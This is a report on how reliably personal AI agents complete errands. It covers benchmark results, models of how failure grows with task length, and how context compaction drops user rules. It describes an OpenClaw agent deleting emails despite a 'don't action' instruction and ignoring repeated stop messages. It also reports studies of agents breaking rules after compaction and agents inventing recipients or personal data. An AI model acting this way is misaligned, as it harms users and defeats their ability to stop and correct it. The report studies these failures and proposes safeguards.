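On average, simple actions were the easiest and coordinated tasks the hardest. In a coordinated task, the agent has to change several things so that they agree, as Ana's agent did with her booking, her calendar and Ben. In one such attempt, an agent opened nine applications but not the one where it was supposed to reserve a table.

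Even when a task requires no changes to any records, an agent can read each one correctly and still overlook that one affects another. One ShellBench task asks for a plan for an afternoon when the user's child must be picked up from school between 3:45 and 4:10. Across all 19 models, 76% of attempts produced a plan that did not properly cover the pickup. In another task, 39% of attempts failed a requirement to reject a train page saved for an earlier trip and to keep a nonrefundable seat from interfering with a pickup.

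Habits are harder to find than facts because they aren't written down in any one record. To work out what Michael usually tips, an agent must collect many orders and decide what counts as typical. Opus 4.6 fully completed 82% of these tasks, compared with 45% for GPT-5.5, but there were only eleven tasks, so each one moves the score by nine points. Opus 4.6 did worse on looking up single facts, at 54%, which suggests that categories this small are weak evidence of which kind of task is harder for a given model. The difference between the two models on habits is larger than the difference between Opus 4.6's two scores, and more likely to be real.

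Agents make a different kind of error when they carry out an action smoothly but choose the wrong person or object. In *MCP-Persona*, a user asked for a polite message to a supervisor, Song Ke, whose account was on Lark. The agent sent it through another app, WeCom, to a recipient it had made up. Other agents entered the phone number of a colleague hosting a meeting where the calendar required her internal ID, because they skipped the ID lookup, a step the request didn't mention. Current models still make this type of mistake. In a ShellBench itinerary task involving two people named Meera, 9% of attempts failed the requirement to name the right one as the contact and keep the client's details from the other.

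### How attempts fail

The judge in MyPCBench wrote an explanation for every criterion that an agent missed, and Jang and colleagues sorted these explanations into five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Missed criteria |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the task was complete | 354 |
| Never opened an application the task required | 323 |
| Gave up at an obstacle, such as a slow page or a pop-up | 129 |
| Started a document but did not save or export it | 47 |
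| Made up personal data instead of looking it up | 31 |

The first two account for about three-quarters of the total, and they often occur together. An agent opens some of the applications, treats the task as finished, and stops, so all the criteria that depend on the remaining applications fail.

These failures happened even though every agent was told not to stop until it had produced and checked the result. The two GPT models accounted for 235 of the 354 criteria missed through early stopping. GPT-5.5 usually stopped well short of the turn limit, so more turns would not have helped it much. Opus 4.6, by contrast, was still completing more tasks as it approached 100 steps. Invented data was the rarest kind of failure, but it may be the hardest for a user to notice, because a made-up value, such as a loyalty tier, looks just like a real one.

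Some of the Claude models' failures were arguably not failures for the user. The models sometimes fetched an application's data with a command, which is often quicker than opening the application on the screen. In one attempt, Claude read the contents of three projects this way and failed because the rubric required it to open them. This would have been fine for a user who wanted a summary of the projects, but not for one who wanted them open on the screen for a meeting.

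### Requests that leave things out

Most benchmark tasks include most of what the user wants, but real requests often leave details out, as when Ana asked for "a night that works" without saying how late she was willing to eat. *π-Bench* (May 2026) tests how agents handle users' unstated needs. It has 100 tasks for five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user has 20 sessions with the agent, and some later tasks depend on preferences or decisions from earlier ones.

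Each opening request leaves out several hidden needs, such as a preferred file format or a limit on how many papers to recommend. A model playing the user keeps track of them. The agent gets credit for a need if it meets it unprompted or asks a question that brings it out, but not if the user has to volunteer the information. If a task has five hidden needs, and the agent meets two unprompted, asks about one, and has to be told the other two, its proactivity score is 60%. A separate completeness score measures how much of a checklist the agent has satisfied by the end, when it has all the information. Because this score gives partial credit, it can't be compared with the full completion rates in other tests.

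GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity, at 67.0%, with 65.6% completeness. Claude Opus 4.6 had 65.5% proactivity and 67.6% completeness. The gap was much wider for Kimi K2.5, which could do much of the work once the user had explained everything explicitly (61.6% completeness) but had only 43.1% proactivity.

Agents scored lowest on completeness in the law trainee's and financier's tasks, which often required judging risk. The gap between completeness and proactivity was largest in handing over legal matters, where agents averaged 84.1% on completeness and 38.1% on proactivity. They could draft the handover document, but often didn't mention missing materials or unfinished follow-ups until the user did.

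The agents seldom asked questions, and their questions uncovered only 8% to 12% of the hidden needs, depending on the model. Users had to supply between 26% and 47% themselves. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions that a task depended on, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points across three models, and completeness by 2.5.

Newer models also meet far fewer of a task's requirements when people phrase requests in their own way. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 74 tasks from existing tests and had a model rewrite each one as different simulated users might ask for it. The agent could ask these users questions. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the average share of requirements met fell from 69% with the original wording to 44% with the rewritten requests. The average was lowest for requests in the style of older users (40%)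 and highest for those in the style of experts in the field (50%).

Missing information explained only some of the lost points. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user asked for and still got it wrong. Only 24% of the agents' questions were about something the user had left out. Neither giving GPT-6 Astra the user's profile nor requiring it to ask a question made up for the lost points.

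In another 11% of the cases, the agent lost points for doing what the user wanted. One simulated user who was hiring a freelancer asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user gave it the top rating, but the original test counted the task as a failure because the agent hadn't sent it.

### How far the scores can be trusted

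These percentages don't measure an agent's chance of succeeding at a given person's errands, because the designers chose difficult tasks. Barres and colleagues, for example, accepted a task only if at least one of four recent models had failed it at least once. A week of ordinary requests would include many easier tasks.

Most of these tests report no human results, so a low score doesn't mean that a person would have done better. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same simulated workdays as the agents, and the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion.

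Most of the grading depends on a model's judgment. People agreed with the model on about 90% of individual decisions in ShellBench, 91.5% in *MCP-Persona* and more than 97% in *π-Bench*. But when a task has seven or eight requirements, one wrong decision can change the result for the whole task. In ShellBench, reviewers overturned 12 of the model's 198 passes and 16 of its 80 fails. Koc and colleagues did not compare grades for whole tasks, so the net effect on the scores is unclear.

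In some benchmarks, the model that graded the agents was also one of the models tested. GPT-6.1 Sol graded ShellBench and came third. GPT-5.4 graded *π-Bench* and simulated its users, and it had the highest proactivity score. *π-Bench* reports that models from Anthropic and Google rechecked a sample of GPT-5.4's grading decisions and disagreed with less than 4% of them. This makes serious favoritism unlikely in that benchmark.

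Jang and colleagues ran each MyPCBench task only once per model. With 184 tasks, chance could move a score near 55% by about seven points in either direction. For the 22 tasks with seven or more applications, the margin is around twenty points. The decline from 66% to 36% for Opus 4.6 is therefore imprecise, but it is more convincing because it fits a pattern across models.

The test setup can matter as much as the model. Jang and colleagues told the GPT models to do the requested work on the screen and use the terminal only to read data. Without that instruction, adding a terminal lowered GPT-5.5's partial credit by about 24 points. The original paper reported 29.3% full completion for GPT-5.5, but by July the leaderboard listed it at 45.1% with the same turn limit and the same kinds of tools, according to Yutori. The leading score, for Opus 4.8, was self-reported and came from a run that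 allowed twice as many steps. A difference of a few points between two entries may therefore have little to do with the models.

Simulated applications make tests repeatable, but they leave out much of what stops agents on the real web. Michael Scott is already signed in everywhere, no site asks him for a code from his phone, and no shop refuses his agent. Some benchmarks trade some control for more realism. Koc and colleagues describe ClawBench as having 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites. WildClawBench has 60 tasks, including ten on safety, and contains hostile content planted for the agent to find. On a live site, an agent may fail because it was blocked or the page changed, rather than because it misunderstood the task.

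## Why longer tasks fail more often and repeated runs differ

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, and a single wrong step makes the task fail. The chance of finishing the task is then p^n.

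If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it would finish Ana's six-step dinner errand 89% of the time, but a 50-step task only 36% of the time. Doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so a 100-step task would succeed 13% of the time. If creating a calendar event on the screen takes a dozen actions, the agent would get them all right 78% of the time, compared with 98% for a single call through a connector.

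Real agents also correct some of their errors. An agent that puts the dinner at the wrong hour may notice when the calendar returns the stored event, and fix it. If it repairs 75% of its errors, the 2% of steps that go wrong shrinks to 0.5% that stay wrong, for an effective success rate of 99.5% per step. Over 50 steps, that more than doubles the chance of finishing.

| Steps | 98% per step, no repairs | 98% per step, 75% of errors repaired |
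|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 97% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |
| 200 | 2% | 37% |

An agent can repair an error only if it notices the error and can undo it. It can't undo a message that the recipient has already read. Very high success rates allow almost no uncorrected errors. An agent that finishes 99% of its 50-step tasks can leave only about one error uncorrected in every 5,000 steps.

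### Testing the model on real attempts

On MyPCBench, which simulates the desktop of Michael Scott, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 66% of the tasks that needed one application. Treating a seven-application task as seven independent one-application tasks gives a rough predicted success rate of 0.66^7, or about 5%. Opus 4.6 actually completed 36% of the tasks that needed seven or more applications. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives 0.4%, and the actual rate was 14%.

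There were only 22 such tasks, but chance is an unlikely explanation because Opus 4.6 had eight successes and the model predicts about one. Some of the tasks also involved more than seven applications, which should have made them even harder. In one successful attempt, which Jang and colleagues reproduce in full, Opus 4.6 planned an awards ceremony in 99 steps across ten applications and met all nine criteria.

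The prediction is too low partly because failures share causes, such as stopping early. Jang and colleagues also found that a page error could lead an agent to leave a spreadsheet unsaved, so one problem made it fail two criteria. When failures occur in the same attempts, more attempts have none. If two parts of a task each fail 20% of the time, both succeed 64% of the time when the failures are independent and 80% when they always coincide.

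Missed criteria were also concentrated in some of the tasks. Tasks had 6.5 criteria on average, and Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% of the credit. It fully completed 55.4% of the tasks, but would have completed only about 27% if it had met or missed each criterion independently.

Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose an agent handles every application correctly in half of its tasks, but has only a 32% chance of getting each application right in the other half. Its average per application is 66%, but it will complete about 50% of its seven-application tasks, nearly all of them from the easy half. Raising 66% to the seventh power gives only about 5%, because that calculation treats every task as equally hard.

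Agents may also recover better when a task involves several applications, since one record can expose a mistake in another. If Ana's agent misreads the date in Ben's message, a clash in her calendar might prompt it to recheck the message. The 66% already includes repairs that the agent made within one application, but not repairs that relied on information from another.

However, a one-application task is an imperfect stand-in for one part of a longer task. It is a complete errand with several criteria, while in a longer task the agent may open an application only to look up a date. But longer tasks also add requirements that no single application has, such as making the booking, the calendar and the message agree. If a task had seven independent parts and each succeeded 86% of the time, the completion rate would be 36%, and Opus 4.6 may well have handled the individual parts that well. The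 gap between 5% and 36% therefore doesn't disprove independence by itself. The clustering of missed criteria is better evidence against independence, though it can't separate shared causes from uneven difficulty.

Each task was run only once, so the results also don't show whether Opus 4.6 would complete the same eight long tasks on a second try.

### Running the same task again

Models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same request can produce a different first step. That step changes the context for the next one, so the attempts can become more different as they continue. Turning off the randomness doesn't fully prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in a busy data center can still change the output. Search results and pages on the live web also change between attempts.

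Researchers summarize repeated attempts with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. They are equal for a single attempt, but as k grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level while pass^k can only fall or stay level. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best of several results, such as a draft, and it also describes an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Pass^k suits errands such as sending messages, because Ana can't choose the best of four messages after Ben has received them all.

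To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of these contain only successes, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because every group of four contains a success. Researchers average the results over all tasks. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

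Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on these measures. For example, Agent A might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Nearly 100% | 90% |

Once Ana learns that agent B can't handle her building's parking permits, she can plan to do those herself and leave the rest to it. With agent A, any errand may fail this week even if it worked last week, so she has to check them all. Trying again usually works with agent A, but this helps only if she notices the failure and the first attempt did no lasting harm. But for an errand she has never given agent B, she faces the same one-in-ten risk of failure with either agent.

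Real agents fall between A and B. In *CoworkerBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of office tasks on a single run and half of them on all three runs. An agent like A would have passed 32% on all three, while an agent like B would have stayed at 68.2%.

### Whether reliability rises with capability

The broadest study of this question is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which first appeared in February 2026. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University derived twelve metrics, in four groups, from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability.

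| Dimension | What the metrics cover | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 |
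| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Had a model check the trajectories |

The later version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 GAIA questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent handles simulated airline customers' requests for refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

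Their measure of consistent outcomes shows the difference between agents A and B. For each task, they take the success rate p and calculate (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The average over tasks would be 0.64 for agent A and 1 for agent B. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

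Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Consistency of outcomes remained low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order.

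Most models handled tool timeouts and errors well. They were less robust to reworded requests, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can start a completely different search. This is a concern for personal agents because people rarely phrase a repeated request the same way.

Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on each is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the failures. On τ-bench, newer models were somewhat better at telling their successes from their failures. On GAIA, this ability had not noticeably improved, and in some of the latest models it was worse. Ana therefore can't assume that her agent completed an errand correctly because it sounds confident.

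Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but serious harm. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Some of the plateau may come from how the study defines reliability. An agent that reaches the right result by different steps each time scores lower on consistency, although few users would mind. A model that improves from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time also becomes less consistent, though more useful. The researchers accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. They used one harness per benchmark, and their results predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the study doesn't establish how consistent agents are as of December 2026.

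### Easy questions under a consistency requirement

More recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that researchers at Google published in November. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with the same task but different details, such as names, wording or layout. The researchers tested 18 models on each question six times.

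The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly, four times each.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
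| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

If the five leaders' errors had been spread evenly and at random, they would have succeeded on all 16 tries only about 60% of the time. They did better because some questions accounted for many of the errors. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to agent B. Its scores for one try, at least one of four, and all four are nearly the same, so it gets most questions either always right or always wrong. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, gives different answers to the same question much more often. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

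Even an agent like B may be hard to plan around, because the questions a model fails do not form an obvious group. When one of the top twelve models made any error in a family of questions, it usually failed only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. A user who sees an agent handle one request correctly therefore can't be sure it will handle a very similar one.

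Consistency on this test has improved quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of families on the strictest measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 73.7%. The results of Rabanser and colleagues look less encouraging, but they tried to separate consistency from accuracy, whereas a requirement to be right every time becomes easier to meet as accuracy rises.

The test doesn't cover agent tasks, because the models answered single questions without using tools, changing anything or building on earlier steps. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so everyday questions should produce fewer failures. People, who saw only one version of each question, answered 90.8% correctly. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, mainly positions and counts. That could matter for agents that work from screenshots,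 although the test images were mostly generated pictures rather than application windows.

### Task length and the half-life model

Researchers can also measure a task's length by how long a person would need for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this mainly for software tasks and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

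In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord suggested that a simple model could explain METR's early results. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in human working time. This is the p^n model with minutes in place of steps. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon, h, is the half-life. The chance of finishing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), so an agent with a two-hour half-life would finish 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks.

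The model also predicts how short tasks must be for higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. For GPT-5, released in 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Ord's model predicts 44 minutes at 80%, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. (METR's 25 minutes is itself read off a fitted curve.)

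In February 2026 Ord revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data convinced him that the chance of failing per minute falls over the course of a task. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the formula, so the chance of finishing becomes 0.5^((t/h)^k). The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and declines when k is below 1. Every model Hamilton tested had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, with no difference between newer and older models. For people, k was about 0.37.

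For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. The table applies both formulas to GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, using the typical k of 0.6.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
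| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |

The declining failure rate gives an estimate closer to METR's 25 minutes at 80% success. Much useful work requires 99% success, but Ord concludes that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain". He notes that METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull curve does. METR's type of curve also fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible.

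A declining failure rate also doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because the estimates come from comparing tasks of different lengths, not from recording when each attempt failed. If some tasks are much harder for a model than others, its failure rate will seem to decline even if it is constant within every task. Uneven difficulty made the p^n model too pessimistic about MyPCBench in the same way.

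The time people take to complete a task may be a poor measure of how difficult it is for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Difficulty hardly increased with length for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, then rose again for longer tasks. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

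Horizons have grown so quickly that METR has had trouble measuring them. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The plausible range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did worse on work that requires judgment than on coding.

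These horizons don't apply to personal errands. Opus 4.6 could do about half of the software tasks that take an expert 12 hours, yet it failed a third of the one-application tasks in MyPCBench, many of which would probably take a person a few minutes. Most errands also fall within the range where Fithian found that length made little difference. If the same holds outside software, Ana gains little by giving her agent only the five-minute errands and doing the twenty-minute ones herself.

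## What agents forget, confuse or invent about the user

Long tasks also go wrong because the agent loses track of what the user told it. By the fiftieth step, the agent may have read hundreds of emails since the user's request, or the harness may have replaced the request with a summary. Other errors last beyond a single task, because agents save notes about their users and reuse them months later.

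### Where an agent's information about the user comes from

What the model knows about Ana comes from four main sources in its context.

| Source | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current session | Ana's request and the emails opened so far | The model overlooks a detail among thousands |
| Retrieved records | A search of her contacts for "Ben" | The search returns the wrong Ben |
| Saved memory | A note from March that Ana cycles to work | The note is out of date |
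| Summaries | A few paragraphs that replace the first hours of a session | The summary omits something she said |

Saved memory usually consists of short notes that the agent writes to a file or database during or after a conversation. In later sessions, the harness loads all the notes or searches for the ones that seem relevant. These notes are often the model's own inferences, unlike the emails in Ana's inbox, which record what someone wrote. If she once asked for advice on cycling gear, the agent may record that she cycles to work every day.

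### How compaction can lose a rule

Most harnesses start compaction when the context window is 90% to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. A model, usually the one doing the task, summarizes the work so far. The harness then replaces the old context with a new one containing the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a prompt to continue. Some harnesses also keep the last few messages word for word. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Lost in Context Compaction*, histories about as long as a novel typically shrank to a few hundred words.

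Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Go through my inbox and suggest what to delete. Do not act until I say so." The inbox holds 600 emails, and the context window fills up after 410.

| Before compaction | In the summary |
|---|---|
| Go through the inbox and suggest what to delete | Goal: clean up Ana's inbox |
| Do not act until I say so | (missing) |
| 410 emails, with the agent's comments | 410 of 600 emails reviewed, 230 old newsletters to delete |
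| The agent is about to open email 411 | Next: review the remaining 190 |

The summary keeps the goal and the progress, so the agent can carry on without noticing a gap. But it omits the rule and changes "suggest" to "clean up". The agent can reopen any email that the summary left out, but it can't look up the rule in the inbox, because Ana stated it only in the conversation that the harness discarded.

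Salle and colleagues suspect that models write summaries to keep the task going, and so drop rules like Ana's, which are needed only to do the task correctly. In their tests, models dropped rules even though the harness gave them an explicit instruction to keep the user's constraints.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's emails

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails against her instructions. Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune, in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Then she gave it her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to," according to Tom's Hardware.

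The agent instead announced a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes Yue's screenshots, in which she wrote "Do not do that," then "Stop don't do anything," and finally "STOP OPENCLAW," but the agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes.

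When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and had now saved a rule in its memory to show a plan and get approval first. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident.

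Her posts and screenshots show the instruction, the agent's plans and the stop messages. How much the agent deleted is less certain. Goldman wrote that it deleted the entire inbox, while the figure of "hundreds" comes from the agent's own report, which may be wrong.

Yue's own explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, since OpenClaw does summarize long sessions automatically. It would also explain why the agent worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which might never have filled the context window. But the press accounts don't include the summary, so readers can't check whether the rule was missing from it. The agent's "I remember" isn't evidence either way, because Yue's question had just put the rule back into its context.

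Compaction also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, since Yue sent them during the deletions. The harness may have held new messages until the agent finished its current run, but the screenshots don't show whether it did.

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction alone could produce such a result. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which ones to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the harness compacted the session into a summary once, at 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They made 20 of these summaries and continued the session from each one five times, with a neutral message such as "Keep going."

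The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it did so in 30 of the 100 continuations afterward. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations whose starting summary had lost the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it (8%). Compaction can therefore cause the kind of failure Yue described, though this doesn't prove that it caused hers.

### How often rules survive

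The same team built a larger test, ConPact, with 15 rules such as "never include my name in your replies." The researchers inserted one rule at a time into long histories from chats, tool-using agents and web research. They then had a range of models and simpler methods compact the histories, and checked whether the rule survived. On average, 17% of the rules did. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller commercial model, kept 98% in one type of history and fewer than 7% in another.

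When and how a user states a rule makes some difference to whether it survives compaction. In the histories of tool-using agents, one setup with gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Calling the rule important raised survival from 24% to 38% when the user hadn't said it applied to the whole session. Repetition also helped, but the benefit leveled off at about 30 repetitions, far more than most people would tolerate.

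ConPact mostly tested small models and built many of its histories by joining separate conversations, so its average may make current products look worse than they are. Salle and colleagues tested larger models on programming tasks that ran for hours. Each task came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. The losses grew because each new summary builds on the last and nothing restores a missing rule. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

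They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people had given their agents 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of these. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. "Do not act until I say so" is the kind of instruction that is lost most often. For two of the three main models, compacting earlier and more often hardly changed task scores, so a benchmark that grades only the finished work would not detect these losses.

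A lost rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often this happens with seven models and nine tasks. Each task set a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later asked the model to break it. No model broke a rule while the rule was in the full context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of attempts. The rate was 38% when the summary had left out the rule and zero when the summary had kept it.

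Chen also had models continue from one another's summaries. Depending on which model took over, agents broke rules in 7% to 13% of attempts when GLM-5.1 had written the summary, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek's model had. A model that usually follows rules can therefore break them because a different, perhaps cheaper, model wrote its summary.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit rose from 15 words to 300. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number, which models tend to follow without being told. Most of what Ana tells her agent is specific to her, so a model is unlikely to follow it by default.

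### Protecting rules from compaction

One remedy is to save the rules before compaction. Wang and colleagues had a second, small model read each of the user's messages and copy any lasting rule to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. The small model captured 90% to 95% of the rules, and agents chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%. Rules about actions, such as not sending messages, were the hardest to capture, at 88%. The published design has no step for removing a rule. If Ana later says "go ahead", the list will still contain "do not act until I say so", and the agent has to work out which instruction applies.

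Ordinary memory notes are a riskier place to keep rules, because many memory systems also merge and shorten their notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that merging kept a fact but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model tested. For example, a note that Ana's sister is pregnant might survive without the warning not to tell anyone yet. Labeling each note with what it authorizes prevented the resulting unauthorized actions.

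A harness can also keep the exact wording of a rule and reinsert it after every compaction, or on every turn. With this method, none of Chen's seven models broke a rule in the main test. The rules took up only about 47 tokens, and agents in a separate test still completed 99% of allowed actions. But the method works only for rules that someone has stated, and a model can still break a rule that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues restated Yue's rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

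The third remedy is for the harness to block every delete call until Ana confirms it, which works even if the model ignores her rule. The check is ordinary code outside the context, so summarizing the context can't remove it. It would have stopped the deletions in the inbox experiment, where the delete tool ran without any approval step. However, someone has to set up the check beforehand, and people tend to state rules in the middle of a conversation, as Yue did. Software can also enforce only what it can recognize, and it can't reliably tell whether an email hints at a friend's illness.

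### Outdated memories

Besides losing rules, an agent can fail by keeping notes that are no longer true. *STALE*, a benchmark by Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents notice that a note is out of date when nobody tells them. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks for advice about a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer it.

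The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. For each, the researchers asked whether the old fact still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did, and made a neutral request that depended on the new situation. The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. The table shows its results for cases like the broken leg, where a change in one part of the user's life affects another.

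| Type of question | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | 69% |
| Neutral request | Suggest a commute plan for this week | 55% |
| Request with a false assumption | Since the user cycles every day, plan the bike's maintenance | 14% |

The model could often identify a fact as outdated when asked, yet it still acted on requests that assumed the fact was true. Most of the specialized memory systems scored below 10%, though they ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model that scored 8.7% on its own. The best of them often retrieved the new information but still answered from the old. A prototype by the same researchers checks which old notes are still valid whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o mini's score to 68% but still failed more than half of the neutral requests, which are closest to ordinary errands. The study dates from May, so Gemini 4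 and other recent models may well do better.

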